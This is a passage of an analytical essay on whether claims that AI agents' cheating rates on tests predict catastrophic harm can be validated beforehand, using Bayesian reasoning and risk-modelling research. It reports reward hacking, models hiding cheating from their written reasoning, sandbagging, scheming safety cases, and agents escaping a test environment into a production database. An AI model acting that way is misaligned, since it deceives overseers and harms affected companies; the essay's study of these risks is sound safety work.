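# Can precursor-based AI safety claims be validated before any catastrophe occurs?

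## What a precursor claim says and what it would mean to validate it

Developers, governments and outside testers often judge how dangerous an AI model is from behaviour much milder than the harm they worry about. A typical claim is that models which cheat more often on agentic tests are more likely to take severely harmful unauthorised actions in use. An agentic test gives a model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work through many steps without a person directing each one. Cheating here means roughly what researchers call reward hacking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as finding an unintended shortcut that scores well without fulfilling the intended goal.

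Gray Swan, an AI security startup, made much the same claim in December 2026 when it published a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat. TechRadar based its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, on Gray Swan's reasoning. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are useful to a company that wants to know which models do honest work on small tasks, but they are evidence about its exposure to catastrophe only if the claim is true.

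A precursor is an observable event or measurement, milder than the feared outcome, that someone uses to judge how likely that outcome is. In this example, the precursor is the cheating rate. The feared outcome, or severe failure, is a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed. Much of the literature is concerned with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. California's law on frontier models sets numerical thresholds, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

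A milder failure falls between the two. It is a real harm of the same general kind as the severe one, but smaller and recoverable. In July 2026, for example, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reports in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the agents took roughly 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days, and that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach.

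A precursor claim is a statement that a precursor's presence raises the probability of a severe failure, or that its absence lowers that probability. A measurement's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome people use it to forecast. A cheating rate might have high predictive validity for milder failures and little or none for severe ones.

### Why anyone relies on precursors

Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk modelling with flood insurance. An insurer can check a flood model's predictions against flood records, but AI catastrophes have not happened, and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed, when it might be too late to restore it. Governments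 therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

Running more tests does not solve this problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how rare a harm can be before a test that finds none stops providing useful evidence. (Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour.) Suppose a tester can run 100,000 independent trials and wants to know whether a model causes harm at a given rate or at half that rate. Observing no harm at least halves the odds on the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. An agent that caused a catastrophe once in a million tasks would have about a 90% chance of completing all 100,000 trials without one. It would then cause ten catastrophes,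 on average, in ten million tasks of ordinary use. Testers therefore measure more common behaviour, such as cheating, and infer the risk of catastrophe from it.

### Alarming and reassuring claims

The inference can run in either direction. An alarming claim infers from bad signs that a catastrophe is likely, and IST's analysis of the Hugging Face break-in is an example. It uses Indications and Warning, a method from intelligence agencies. In February 2026, IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed applying this method to AI. Analysts list indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours, and rate these on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control. IST rated the break-in and two other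 groups of incidents from the same summer at Level 2. Level 5 has never occurred, so there is no record of how often Level 2 incidents lead to it.

A reassuring precursor claim infers safety from the absence of warning signs. Google DeepMind made such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. It argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the case rests on a theory that a model must have both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is under test) to cause severe harm. If that theory is right, poor scores on tests of those abilities are evidence of safety. The reviewers objected that ordinary unreliability, without a misaligned goal, could also cause severe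 harm.

Their objection shows that reassurance requires much more than alarm does. Raising the alarm over cheating requires one route from cheating to catastrophe that is likely enough to matter, while taking comfort from a low cheating rate requires every serious route to pass through whatever the test measured. That requirement is harder to meet if analysts have missed some of the routes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that they have, because many of the risks of frontier AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities.

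A critic who cites 62.8% as evidence of danger and a vendor who cites 0.8% as evidence of safety both depend on a link between cheating and catastrophe that nobody has observed.

### Three things called validation

People use "validation" for at least three different checks, and much confusion comes from reporting success on one as success on another.

The most basic check is whether testers have measured the signal correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, but that models did not reliably report it when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. A tester who relied on models' own reports would therefore undercount. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is defined. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* explains that AISI counts any action that reaches the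 goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. In tests of hacking skill with 475 runs per model, it reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs, chance alone can shift each figure by about three percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. Researchers can make these checks now, but the results are not evidence about catastrophe.

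A more demanding check is whether the signal predicts milder failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. In principle, a researcher could test whether models with high cheating rates appear in such a list more often than expected from their share of use.

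Huang and colleagues ran a laboratory version of this check. They scored 13 models on three factors (misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring) using 29 tasks that took fairly few resources to run, and multiplied the results into one score. Then they put the same models through 400 longer simulated cases, counting a failure only when the agent completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model failed to detect it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. It dropped to 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario.

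Huang and colleagues call this result "predictive validity", which is accurate for simulated failures, though even there it deserves some caution. With only thirteen models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, by the usual approximation. Some of the scenarios also push the agent toward failure. In one, the agent was instructed to hide a copy of some attack software before deleting the original, so a "failure" there partly measures obedience to a bad instruction. The researchers themselves list the reliance on contained simulations as a limitation.

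The last of the three checks is whether the signal predicts severe failures, and it matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe. Kaur takes the standard for it from medicine, where a stand-in measurement supports claims about the outcome that matters only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. This check is the only one of the three that nobody can carry out for AI today, because it requires severe failures to compare the signal with.

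The gap raises the question of whether the cheating claim is falsifiable, which the philosopher Karl Popper considered the mark of a scientific claim. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The cheating claim is falsifiable in principle, because a run of catastrophes caused by models that hardly ever cheat would be strong evidence against it, but nobody can collect that evidence before any catastrophe occurs.

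### Prior, likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Short of a decisive test, evidence can still make a claim more or less probable, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. It needs two inputs. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

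odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model would take a severely harmful unauthorised action during a year of wide use. The model then cheats on more than a tenth of its agentic tests. The assessor believes that 60% of models that would do such harm would cheat that much, and that 20% of harmless models would too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/20, or 3, which raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 3:9 and the probability from 10% to 25%.

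If the model had cheated less than that, the ratio would have been 40 divided by 80, or one half. The odds would have fallen to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

In these terms, the cheating claim is that the likelihood ratio for frequent cheating is greater than 1. If it is, the ratio for infrequent cheating must be below 1, so if frequent cheating is alarming, infrequent cheating is at least somewhat reassuring. The two results can differ greatly in strength, though, and the strength of a clean result depends on how common the harm would be. Kaur calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces nothing harmful, again comparing a given harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result cuts the odds of that rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and a 10% prior on the higher rate falls only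 to about 8%.

The weak point in the assessor's calculation is the 60%. A doctor could get the corresponding figure for a disease by counting patients who had it, but nobody has a collection of catastrophic models to count. The number has to come from a theory of how such models would behave, from milder failures, or from experience in other fields. The same rule also applies to the precursor claim itself. Someone unsure whether cheating predicts severe harm can raise or lower the probability they give that claim as related evidence comes in.

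### Sceptics and defenders

Sceptics hold that nobody can validate a precursor claim before the first severe failure. They argue that only outcomes can test a claim about outcomes, and that success in forecasting small or simulated harms does not show whether the link holds for large ones. Jackson and colleagues have not given up on risk modelling, but they say that nobody can show a risk model is valid without checking it against the outcomes it exists to help prevent, a point most sceptics would accept. A sceptic need not think AI is safe. Some may expect a catastrophe and therefore distrust every reassuring test score, while others find catastrophe implausible and see no reason to worry about a chatbot that games its tests. Both can point to experts who treat the link as unproven. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether present misbehaviour foreshadows anything that could contribute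 to loss of control, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists as a topic for future research which indicators would mark a mild deviation as a warning shot for something worse.

Defenders hold that theory, analogues and updating can justify a precursor claim before any severe failure. For cheating, the theory is that the mild and severe behaviours may share a cause. Gray Swan argues that rewarding a model whenever its work passes some check can teach it to satisfy the check and skip the work, and that this habit can be a large source of misalignment. IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* adds that loss of control happens incrementally, with a model first withholding information, then misleading people, then acting against their intentions, which would give observers early stages to record. An analogue is another field or system, such as nuclear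 power, in which people used milder signs to forecast a severe outcome that they could later observe. Updating means using Bayes' rule to revise the probability of the claim as each piece of such evidence arrives. Defenders can also draw on a proposal from Jackson and colleagues for partial validation, in which researchers check the components of a risk model separately. For example, researchers could run a controlled trial of how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with the figure the risk model assumed. Jackson and colleagues require only that validation give decision-makers enough information to choose reasonably under uncertainty, which is a much lower standard than a flood insurer can meet.

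## The objection that only a severe failure could test the claim

Sceptics doubt that AI can meet even that lower standard. For the cheating claim, their argument has four premises:

1. Validating a forecast means comparing it with outcomes of the kind it forecasts.
2. The cheating claim forecasts severe failures.
3. No severe failure has happened.
4. Every milder observation fits both the view that cheating is linked to severe failure and the view that it is not.

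If all four are true, nobody can validate the claim before the first severe failure.

Defenders can accept the first three premises, at least if "validating" means checking a signal against the outcome that matters. They dispute the fourth, which is ambiguous. An observation can "fit" two views, in that neither rules it out, and still be much more probable if one of them is true. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, it could be fair, or it could be a trick coin that lands heads 90% of the time. But the trick coin would give that result about 39% of the time and the fair coin only about 1% of the time, so the tosses are strong evidence for the trick coin. To reach their conclusion, sceptics need a stronger version of the premise, in which every milder observation is exactly as probable whether or not the link holds, so that every likelihood ratio is 1.

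The first severe failure might also provide less evidence than sceptics expect. Suppose that half of all AI use goes to models that cheat often, and that the claim, if true, makes those models three times as likely as the rest to cause a catastrophe. The first catastrophe would then have a 75% chance of coming from a frequent cheater if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if cheating makes no difference. If it did come from a frequent cheater, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 60%. If the claim is true, it would take about 18 catastrophes, on average, to raise the odds tenfold. Investigators could also reconstruct what the model did and why, but they can do the same for milder failures.

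### The validation dilemma

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, describe the problem as it arises in risk modelling. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid until there are outcomes to check it against, but waiting for catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the model. The workshop did not resolve this dilemma.

Acting on a warning makes the claim even harder to test. If a developer holds back a model because it cheats on half its tests, and no catastrophe follows, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused one.

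Besides partial validation, the workshop proposed checking a risk model's internal quality. One method is sensitivity analysis, where the modeller varies an uncertain input to see how much the final estimate changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. Another method is to check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass such checks without representing real risks accurately. For example, a model could pass both checks while wrongly treating cheating as the main driver of catastrophe.

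Jackson and colleagues also argue that how good evidence must be depends on its use, and that a model can be adequate for prioritizing safety measures but too weak to assure anyone that a system is safe. The dilemma rules out one kind of evidence, comparison with severe outcomes, but leaves open how useful other kinds are.

### Three strengths of "unfalsifiable"

Critics who call a claim about AI catastrophe unfalsifiable may mean any of three things:

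- **Untestable in principle:** no observation could ever count for or against it.
- **Untestable in advance:** observations could count, but none made before the catastrophe.
- **Weakly testable in advance:** earlier observations count, but only a little.

The cheating claim is testable in principle. It would become untestable only if its supporters explained away every catastrophe caused by a model that hardly ever cheats, for example by insisting that the model must have cheated where nobody was looking.

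The dilemma in Jackson and colleagues rests only on the lack of severe outcomes, which shows at most that the claim is weakly testable in advance. To show that it is untestable in advance, a sceptic needs a reason why earlier, weaker systems should provide no evidence about later ones. The best-known reasons come from people who expect a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI development, wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that no demonstration can really show the capabilities that worry it most until it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, though the ideas must work on AI that could.

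MIRI does not take those arguments to show that earlier observations are worthless, which would make its own evidence worthless too. The same strategy document supports other groups' efforts to demonstrate "intermediate or precursor capabilities". This may be partly for persuasion, since the document is about winning over policymakers. But MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* also rejects the idea that companies can study future risks scientifically only by continuing to build frontier models. It offers the principle that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones, and cites the last 50,000 years of life on Earth as evidence. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, says that events are bearing out MIRI's predictions about how models at today's level would be misaligned, including deception, hacking and "brittle proxies"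 (roughly, stand-in goals that stop matching the intended ones).

These are claims to have passed tests in advance, but the tests were fairly easy. We can't infer from the advantage of intelligence whether a model that cheats on coding tasks would do something worse. Sabien's categories are broad, and a prediction that models will sometimes deceive people is much easier to satisfy than a prediction of which models will do it and how often.

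### What Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask for

The best-known recent version of this objection comes from the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence. They call a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand a catastrophe, or even an unfriendly superintelligence, as proof.

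They also complain that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AI systems to plot against humanity now, but people rarely if ever catch them doing so. (They wrote before the incidents of summer 2026, though the break-in at Hugging Face was far from a plot to kill everyone.) They further object that Yudkowsky and Soares have always responded to apparent counterevidence by saying that their theory was compatible with it.

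These complaints are partly inconsistent. If the theory predicts visible plotting and nobody sees any, that is evidence against it, so the theory is falsifiable. The complaint about compatibility concerns how people defend the theory, and it is the more serious one for precursor claims.

In a point-by-point commentary on the essay, S.K. answers that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that leading models can probably detect when someone is testing them. On this view, both safe and dangerous models would behave well today.

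That reply makes it hard to also treat bad behaviour as a warning. If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to pass a test, they are equally likely to fail it, and a failure is no evidence of danger. For a failure to be a warning when a pass offers almost no reassurance, the two pass rates must differ slightly. Suppose 98% of dangerous models and 99.9% of harmless ones would pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, while a failure has a ratio of 20. Some rare and shocking behaviour might fit this pattern, but cheating as such cannot, because AISI found that every model it tested attempted it. Only how often models cheat, or how they do it, could help distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

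A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence, saying that logical arguments count too and that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour only in very capable models. The commenter wrote that if a person can already work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough for concern about a future model able to do the same. This is a fair reason to take the possibility seriously before seeing it, and it helps to set a prior, but it does not test that prior.

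The cheating claim is in a better position than the theory in the book. Barnett and colleagues say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and reward hacking is one of their two examples. We can also derive predictions about earlier systems from the claim. If cheating reflects a general disposition to get around rules, models that cheat more in tests should also take more unauthorised actions in ordinary use, after allowing for how widely people use them. Training that reduces cheating should reduce those actions too. Either prediction could fail this year. Even if both held, that would not be enough to convince Barnett and colleagues of catastrophe, because they see a huge difference between accepting specific risks in certain contexts and concluding that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

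### Testable against whom?

How testable a claim is also depends on the rival claim it is compared with. This point came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, where 1a3orn complained that people who forecast AI doom make too few surprising predictions about what comes before it. 1a3orn wrote that before society moves into bunkers, someone who prophesies doom by asteroid should be able to say where in the sky to look for it.

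The reply used a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Observers can test the claim that the fire will grow and kill the dog against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will survive. If two views predict the same observations, neither is falsifiable relative to the other, so the optimist has no more right than the pessimist to complain about untestability.

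The cheating claim has two such rivals. One is that cheating on tests is a quirk of tests and predicts nothing outside them. Researchers can test the claim against that view now by comparing cheating rates with records of real incidents. The other is that cheating predicts small harms but not catastrophes. This rival makes nearly the same predictions about small harms as the claim does, so forecasting them correctly does little to show which is right. The milder failures might still help a little, because a link with cheating that weakened as incidents became more serious would favour the rival, while a steady link would favour the claim.

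Because of this symmetry, a sceptic can't infer that there is no link from the fact that nobody can test it, and a vendor can't treat the lack of proof as a sign of safety. But the symmetry doesn't support the defenders' view either. When two views predict the same observations, those observations give no reason to change the probability a person already gave each one.

The symmetry is also incomplete for forecasts with no deadline. If one person says that a catastrophe will come eventually and another says it never will, a catastrophe would refute the second at once, but no number of quiet years would strictly refute the first, and ten would barely count against it. Quiet years are stronger evidence against a forecast that states a rate. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe each year should see about a 35% chance of ten quiet years in a row, while someone who thinks catastrophe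 practically impossible should be almost certain of them. Ten quiet years would therefore cut the odds on the first of these views, relative to the second, to about a third of what they were.

### Weak tests, and claims that are never at risk

The other main reply to the sceptic is that a weak test still provides some evidence. A single result with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a 10% probability only to about 12%, but ten independent results of the same strength would have a combined ratio of about 6 and raise it to about 41%. If all ten tests share a flaw, such as scenarios that models can easily recognise as tests, the results are not independent and may provide little more evidence than one.

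Sceptics reasonably reply that evidence adds up in this way only if some result could have counted against the claim, and none can if its supporters revise it after every result. Suppose a model cheats on half its tests, and a defender of the claim calls that alarming. The next model hardly cheats, and the defender says it must have noticed it was being tested. A third hardly cheats and shows no sign of having noticed, and the defender says the tests missed the dangerous behaviour. Any one of these explanations might be correct, but a defender who would give all of them has ensured that no result could lower their confidence in the claim.

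An assessor who would become more worried after either result of a test should have been more worried to begin with. Under Bayes' rule, a person's probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The assessor in the earlier example initially put the chance of severe harm at 10%. Frequent cheating, which had a 24% chance of occurring, would raise that to 25%, and infrequent cheating, which had a 76% chance, would lower it to about 5%. The weighted average is 10%, the same as the initial probability.

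Lowering the probability of a claim after a bad result is how updating should work. Revision becomes evasion when someone changes the claim to avoid lowering its probability. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggests one way to prevent this, which is for OpenAI to publicly commit to a falsifiable statement about its ability to control its AI, worded so that failure would be impossible to deny. If the company had declared that no agent would get out of its isolated test environments, the July 2026 break-out would have refuted that statement. The post leaves open whether anyone can find a statement that is testable, bears strongly on the need for extreme measures, would get decision-makers' attention, and would be acceptable to a company.

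A more modest method is to record the assumption behind each number, with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, as participants wanted in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report. The assessor's example shows how researchers can use such a record to test a claim before any catastrophe. The assessor assumed that 60% of harmful models would cheat on more than a tenth of their tests, and that 20% of harmless ones would. Nobody can check the 60% yet, but researchers can check the 20%. "Harmless" here means only that a model gets through a year of wide use without causing severe harm, and every widely used model so far has done that, so researchers can count how many of them cheat that often. If half of them do, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the probability of harm after frequent cheating falls from 25% to about 12%. The assessor could not bring the ratio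 back to 3 by raising the 60% figure, because it would have to be 150%.

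## Write the claim so that its parts can fail

Like the assessor's calculation, the cheating claim has parts that researchers can check today. It depends on a chain of at least five statements, and only the last cannot be checked at all.

| Link | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that now? |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures cheating | Reviewers read the runs counted as cheating and find that most broke no rule | Yes |
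| The tendency persists across tasks | The models that cheat most on coding tasks cheat no more than the others on different work | Yes |
| It appears in real use | Frequent cheaters attempt no more unauthorised actions per million ordinary tasks than other models | Partly, because few people outside the companies can see the logs |
| It produces milder harm | Models that attempt more unauthorised actions cause no more recoverable harm | Partly, because confirmed incidents are few and reporting is uneven |
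| It produces severe harm | Frequent cheaters cause no more catastrophes than models that rarely cheat | No |

Refuting any one link breaks the chain. If models that cheat often behave no worse than other models in ordinary use, a high cheating rate is no longer a reason to expect catastrophe by this route.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a design that could test whether the tendency persists across tasks. The study ran five models through ten kinds of routine operational work, five times each, always with strong pressure to finish, weakened rules and an unsafe action available. The models ranked in broadly the same order as in an earlier experiment. The study counted boundary violations, so a test of the cheating claim would also need cheating rates measured beforehand.

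Evidence from real use needs more care, because incidents depend on the model's environment as well as the model. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) separates an agent's disposition to attempt something outside its task from the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Suppose one model makes such an attempt in 1 of every 100 tasks, at a company whose controls stop 99% of attempts. Another does so in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, at a company whose controls stop 90%. Both succeed once in 10,000 tasks, although the first model is ten times as likely to try. Researchers who count only successful attempts would miss this difference, so they also need logs of blocked ones.

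Even when each link holds, an early stage can be a weak predictor of a later one. In the simplest case, where each stage is linearly related to the next and nothing else connects them, the correlations multiply. If each of the first four links has a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the measured cheating rate and milder harm is only 0.24. Researchers should therefore test that overall relationship directly, as well as each link.

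### What to write down beforehand

Many existing risk thresholds are too vague to test. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI companies' thresholds for dangerous hacking ability and found undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which they warn could lead to "ever-shifting thresholds". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make the same point about forecasts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly damages stay flat, that is substantial evidence against the model, but a forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

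The prediction also needs to be tested against a mundane explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on an informal "know-it-when-you-see-it" standard and did not say which mundane explanations they had to rule out. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A mundane explanation of cheating by AI models is that they do it when a task is impossible or its rules are unclear. Testers could check this by giving the same models versions of the tasks that have clear rules and can be solved without cheating. If the cheating disappears, the original rate was due more to the tasks than to the models.

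Whoever makes the prediction should write down five things before any results arrive: the cheating rate that counts as a warning, the harm that counts as the outcome, the period over which to count it, the share of harmless models that the test may wrongly flag, and the result that would refute the claim. The complete example below uses illustrative numbers that don't come from any study.

> On 1 January 2027, a tester publishes the cheating rates of 40 models on a fixed set of agentic tasks and flags every model that cheats on more than 10% of them. The predicted outcome is an unauthorised action in ordinary use that costs someone at least $10,000 and that people later put right. Reviewers who do not know the cheating rates examine each model's first million logged tasks of 2027. The tester predicts that the flagged models will include at least 60% of the models that cause such an incident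 and at most 20% of those that cause none, which is the tolerated false alarm rate. The tester will abandon the claim if the flagged share of the harmful models is less than 1.5 times that of the others.

This example applies the assessor's percentages to milder harm. Suppose that 10 models cause an incident and 30 do not. If the true shares flagged for cheating are exactly 60% and 20%, the claim would still fail by chance about 5% of the time. If cheating is unrelated to harm and the tester flags 30% of models in both groups, the claim would survive about 25% of the time. The claim is therefore nearly four times as likely to survive in the first case as in the second, so survival would raise a person's confidence in it from 50% to about 79%. Failure would lower that confidence from 50% to about 6%.

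These figures treat the 40 models as independent, which is generous because models from one developer share much of their training. The prediction also covers only milder harm, so a success would support the first four links but not the last.

### Checking the parts of a risk model

Researchers can apply the methods mentioned earlier, partial validation, sensitivity analysis and the tracking of assumptions, to the cheating claim today.

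For partial validation, researchers could run a controlled trial of whether cheating carries over from tests to work. They would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, one with a grader that shortcuts can fool and one with a grader that catches them. They would then give both copies the same simulated office work, with an unauthorised shortcut available, and count how often each copy took it. Because only the graders differed, a clear difference in those counts would show that this kind of training causes the behaviour. Murray and colleagues want to register their predicted effect sizes before trials of how much AI helps hackers.

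Murray and colleagues also tested their review process by giving an expert twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that he read critically, but it does not show that the other nine estimates were right.

Testing one component doesn't show that the others work, or that they all work together. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. If one misconfiguration can disable both, that rate could be 10%. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that most current risk models assume independence, that this assumption is rarely justified, and that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be dependent.

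The assessor's example gives a 25% chance of severe harm after frequent cheating, and varying one input at a time shows how much that estimate depends on each. Raising the share of harmful models that cheat frequently from 40% to 80% raises the estimate from 18% to 31%. Raising the share of harmless models that do so from 10% to 50% lowers it from 40% to 12%. Over these ranges, the share for harmless models, which researchers can check, affects the estimate more than the share for harmful models, which they can't. The prior has the largest effect, since raising it from 1% to 30% raises the estimate from 3% to 56%.

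Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, applied the method to a model based on the Hugging Face break-in. In the model, an outside incident requires five events in sequence: reward hacking, escape from containment, usable access (such as working credentials), persistence, and failed detection. They simulated four security set-ups 100,000 times each. An incident occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls and 0.3% of runs with strong controls at every layer. They then randomly changed every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction, 300 times, and strong controls at every layer were safest each time.

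This is less impressive than it sounds, because the set-up with every control strong was almost certain to show the lowest risk. The model assumes that every control reduces risk, and a change of 25% cannot turn a reduction into an increase. The size of the reduction, which ranged from 74% to 98%, is more informative. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check their absolute rates.

Their model also suggests a rival explanation for the cheating claim. The agent's capability had the strongest correlation with incidents, and it appears in the equations for both reward hacking and escape. If more capable agents both cheat more and escape more easily, cheating rates could predict harm even if the tendency to cheat does not contribute to it. Sensitivity analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations because it varies the model's inputs but keeps its structure fixed.

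Tracking assumptions means recording them and reopening an estimate when one of its assumptions changes. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also propose that assessors record, for each path to harm, how the result would change if a critical assumption changed. For the cheating claim, one such assumption might be that models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough, and that changes in the evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt updates. Even a well-kept list can contain false assumptions and omit ones that nobody noticed making.

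### Blaming a side assumption

No prediction follows from the cheating claim alone. The 2027 prediction also depends on the assumptions that the tests brought out the models' real behaviour, that companies gave flagged and unflagged models similar work and supervision, and that incidents in both groups were equally likely to become known. If the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failure itself. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

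Some of these side assumptions are doubtful. Murray and colleagues point out that their own risk estimates depend on accurate tests. Testers may put in too little effort to bring out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Either would make the estimates too low in every risk model, and they expect this uncertainty to matter more than any other parameter.

Suppose that flagged models cause no more harm than the rest in 2027. A defender might say that companies supervised those models more closely, which could well be true, since publishing the cheating rates would give companies a reason to. If the prediction succeeds, sceptics could likewise explain it away by saying that investigators looked harder at models with a bad reputation and so found more incidents.

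Both sides can limit such excuses by agreeing beforehand to measure the side assumptions. The tester could record how many of each model's actions a person reviewed and how thoroughly investigators searched each model's logs. A failure would then count against the claim unless those records supported an excuse for it.

### Leaving out a path

The five-link chain runs from tests, through ordinary use, to harm. The Hugging Face break-in went straight from a test to harm. It began inside a cybersecurity evaluation, when the agents searched for solutions to its challenges and found exposed credentials. A tester who counted only incidents in ordinary use would have left it out, even though it is one of the clearest cases of cheating leading to real harm. Leaving it out would have hidden both evidence for the claim and a source of danger.

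Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors look for missing paths by working forward from what a system can do and backward from a harm to whatever could have produced it. Working backward from "an AI agent breaks into another company's database", an assessor would look for agents with hacking skill, a reason to use it and some route to the internet. Agents in a hacking test have the skill and a reason, so the assessor would at least have to ask whether they also have a route. Searching in both directions makes finding a path more likely but cannot guarantee it, as analysts of nuclear reactors also learned.

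Risk models can account for the remaining paths with a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens through a cause the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they do not claim to have included every path. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop, that many current methods may in effect produce only lower bounds on risk. This matters most for reassuring claims. If the chain through cheating carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and the omitted paths add 1 in 1,000, eliminating cheating entirely would remove only about 9% of the total risk.

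## Set a prior from theory and show how much it decides

The assessor's estimate of severe harm depended more on the 10% prior than on any other part of the calculation. A flood insurer can base a prior on past floods, but a prior for an AI catastrophe has to come from an account of how the harm would happen, the record of the process that produced the model, or expert judgement.

### Where a prior can come from

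A causal account is the most useful of these because other people can check its parts. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events, each with a probability distribution. They do so partly because building one requires stating what would have to be true for the catastrophe to occur. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a general tendency to break rules, a 40% chance that a model with that tendency would get an opportunity to do severe harm during the year, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives 10%. Anyone who thinks that is too high can say which number they dispute.

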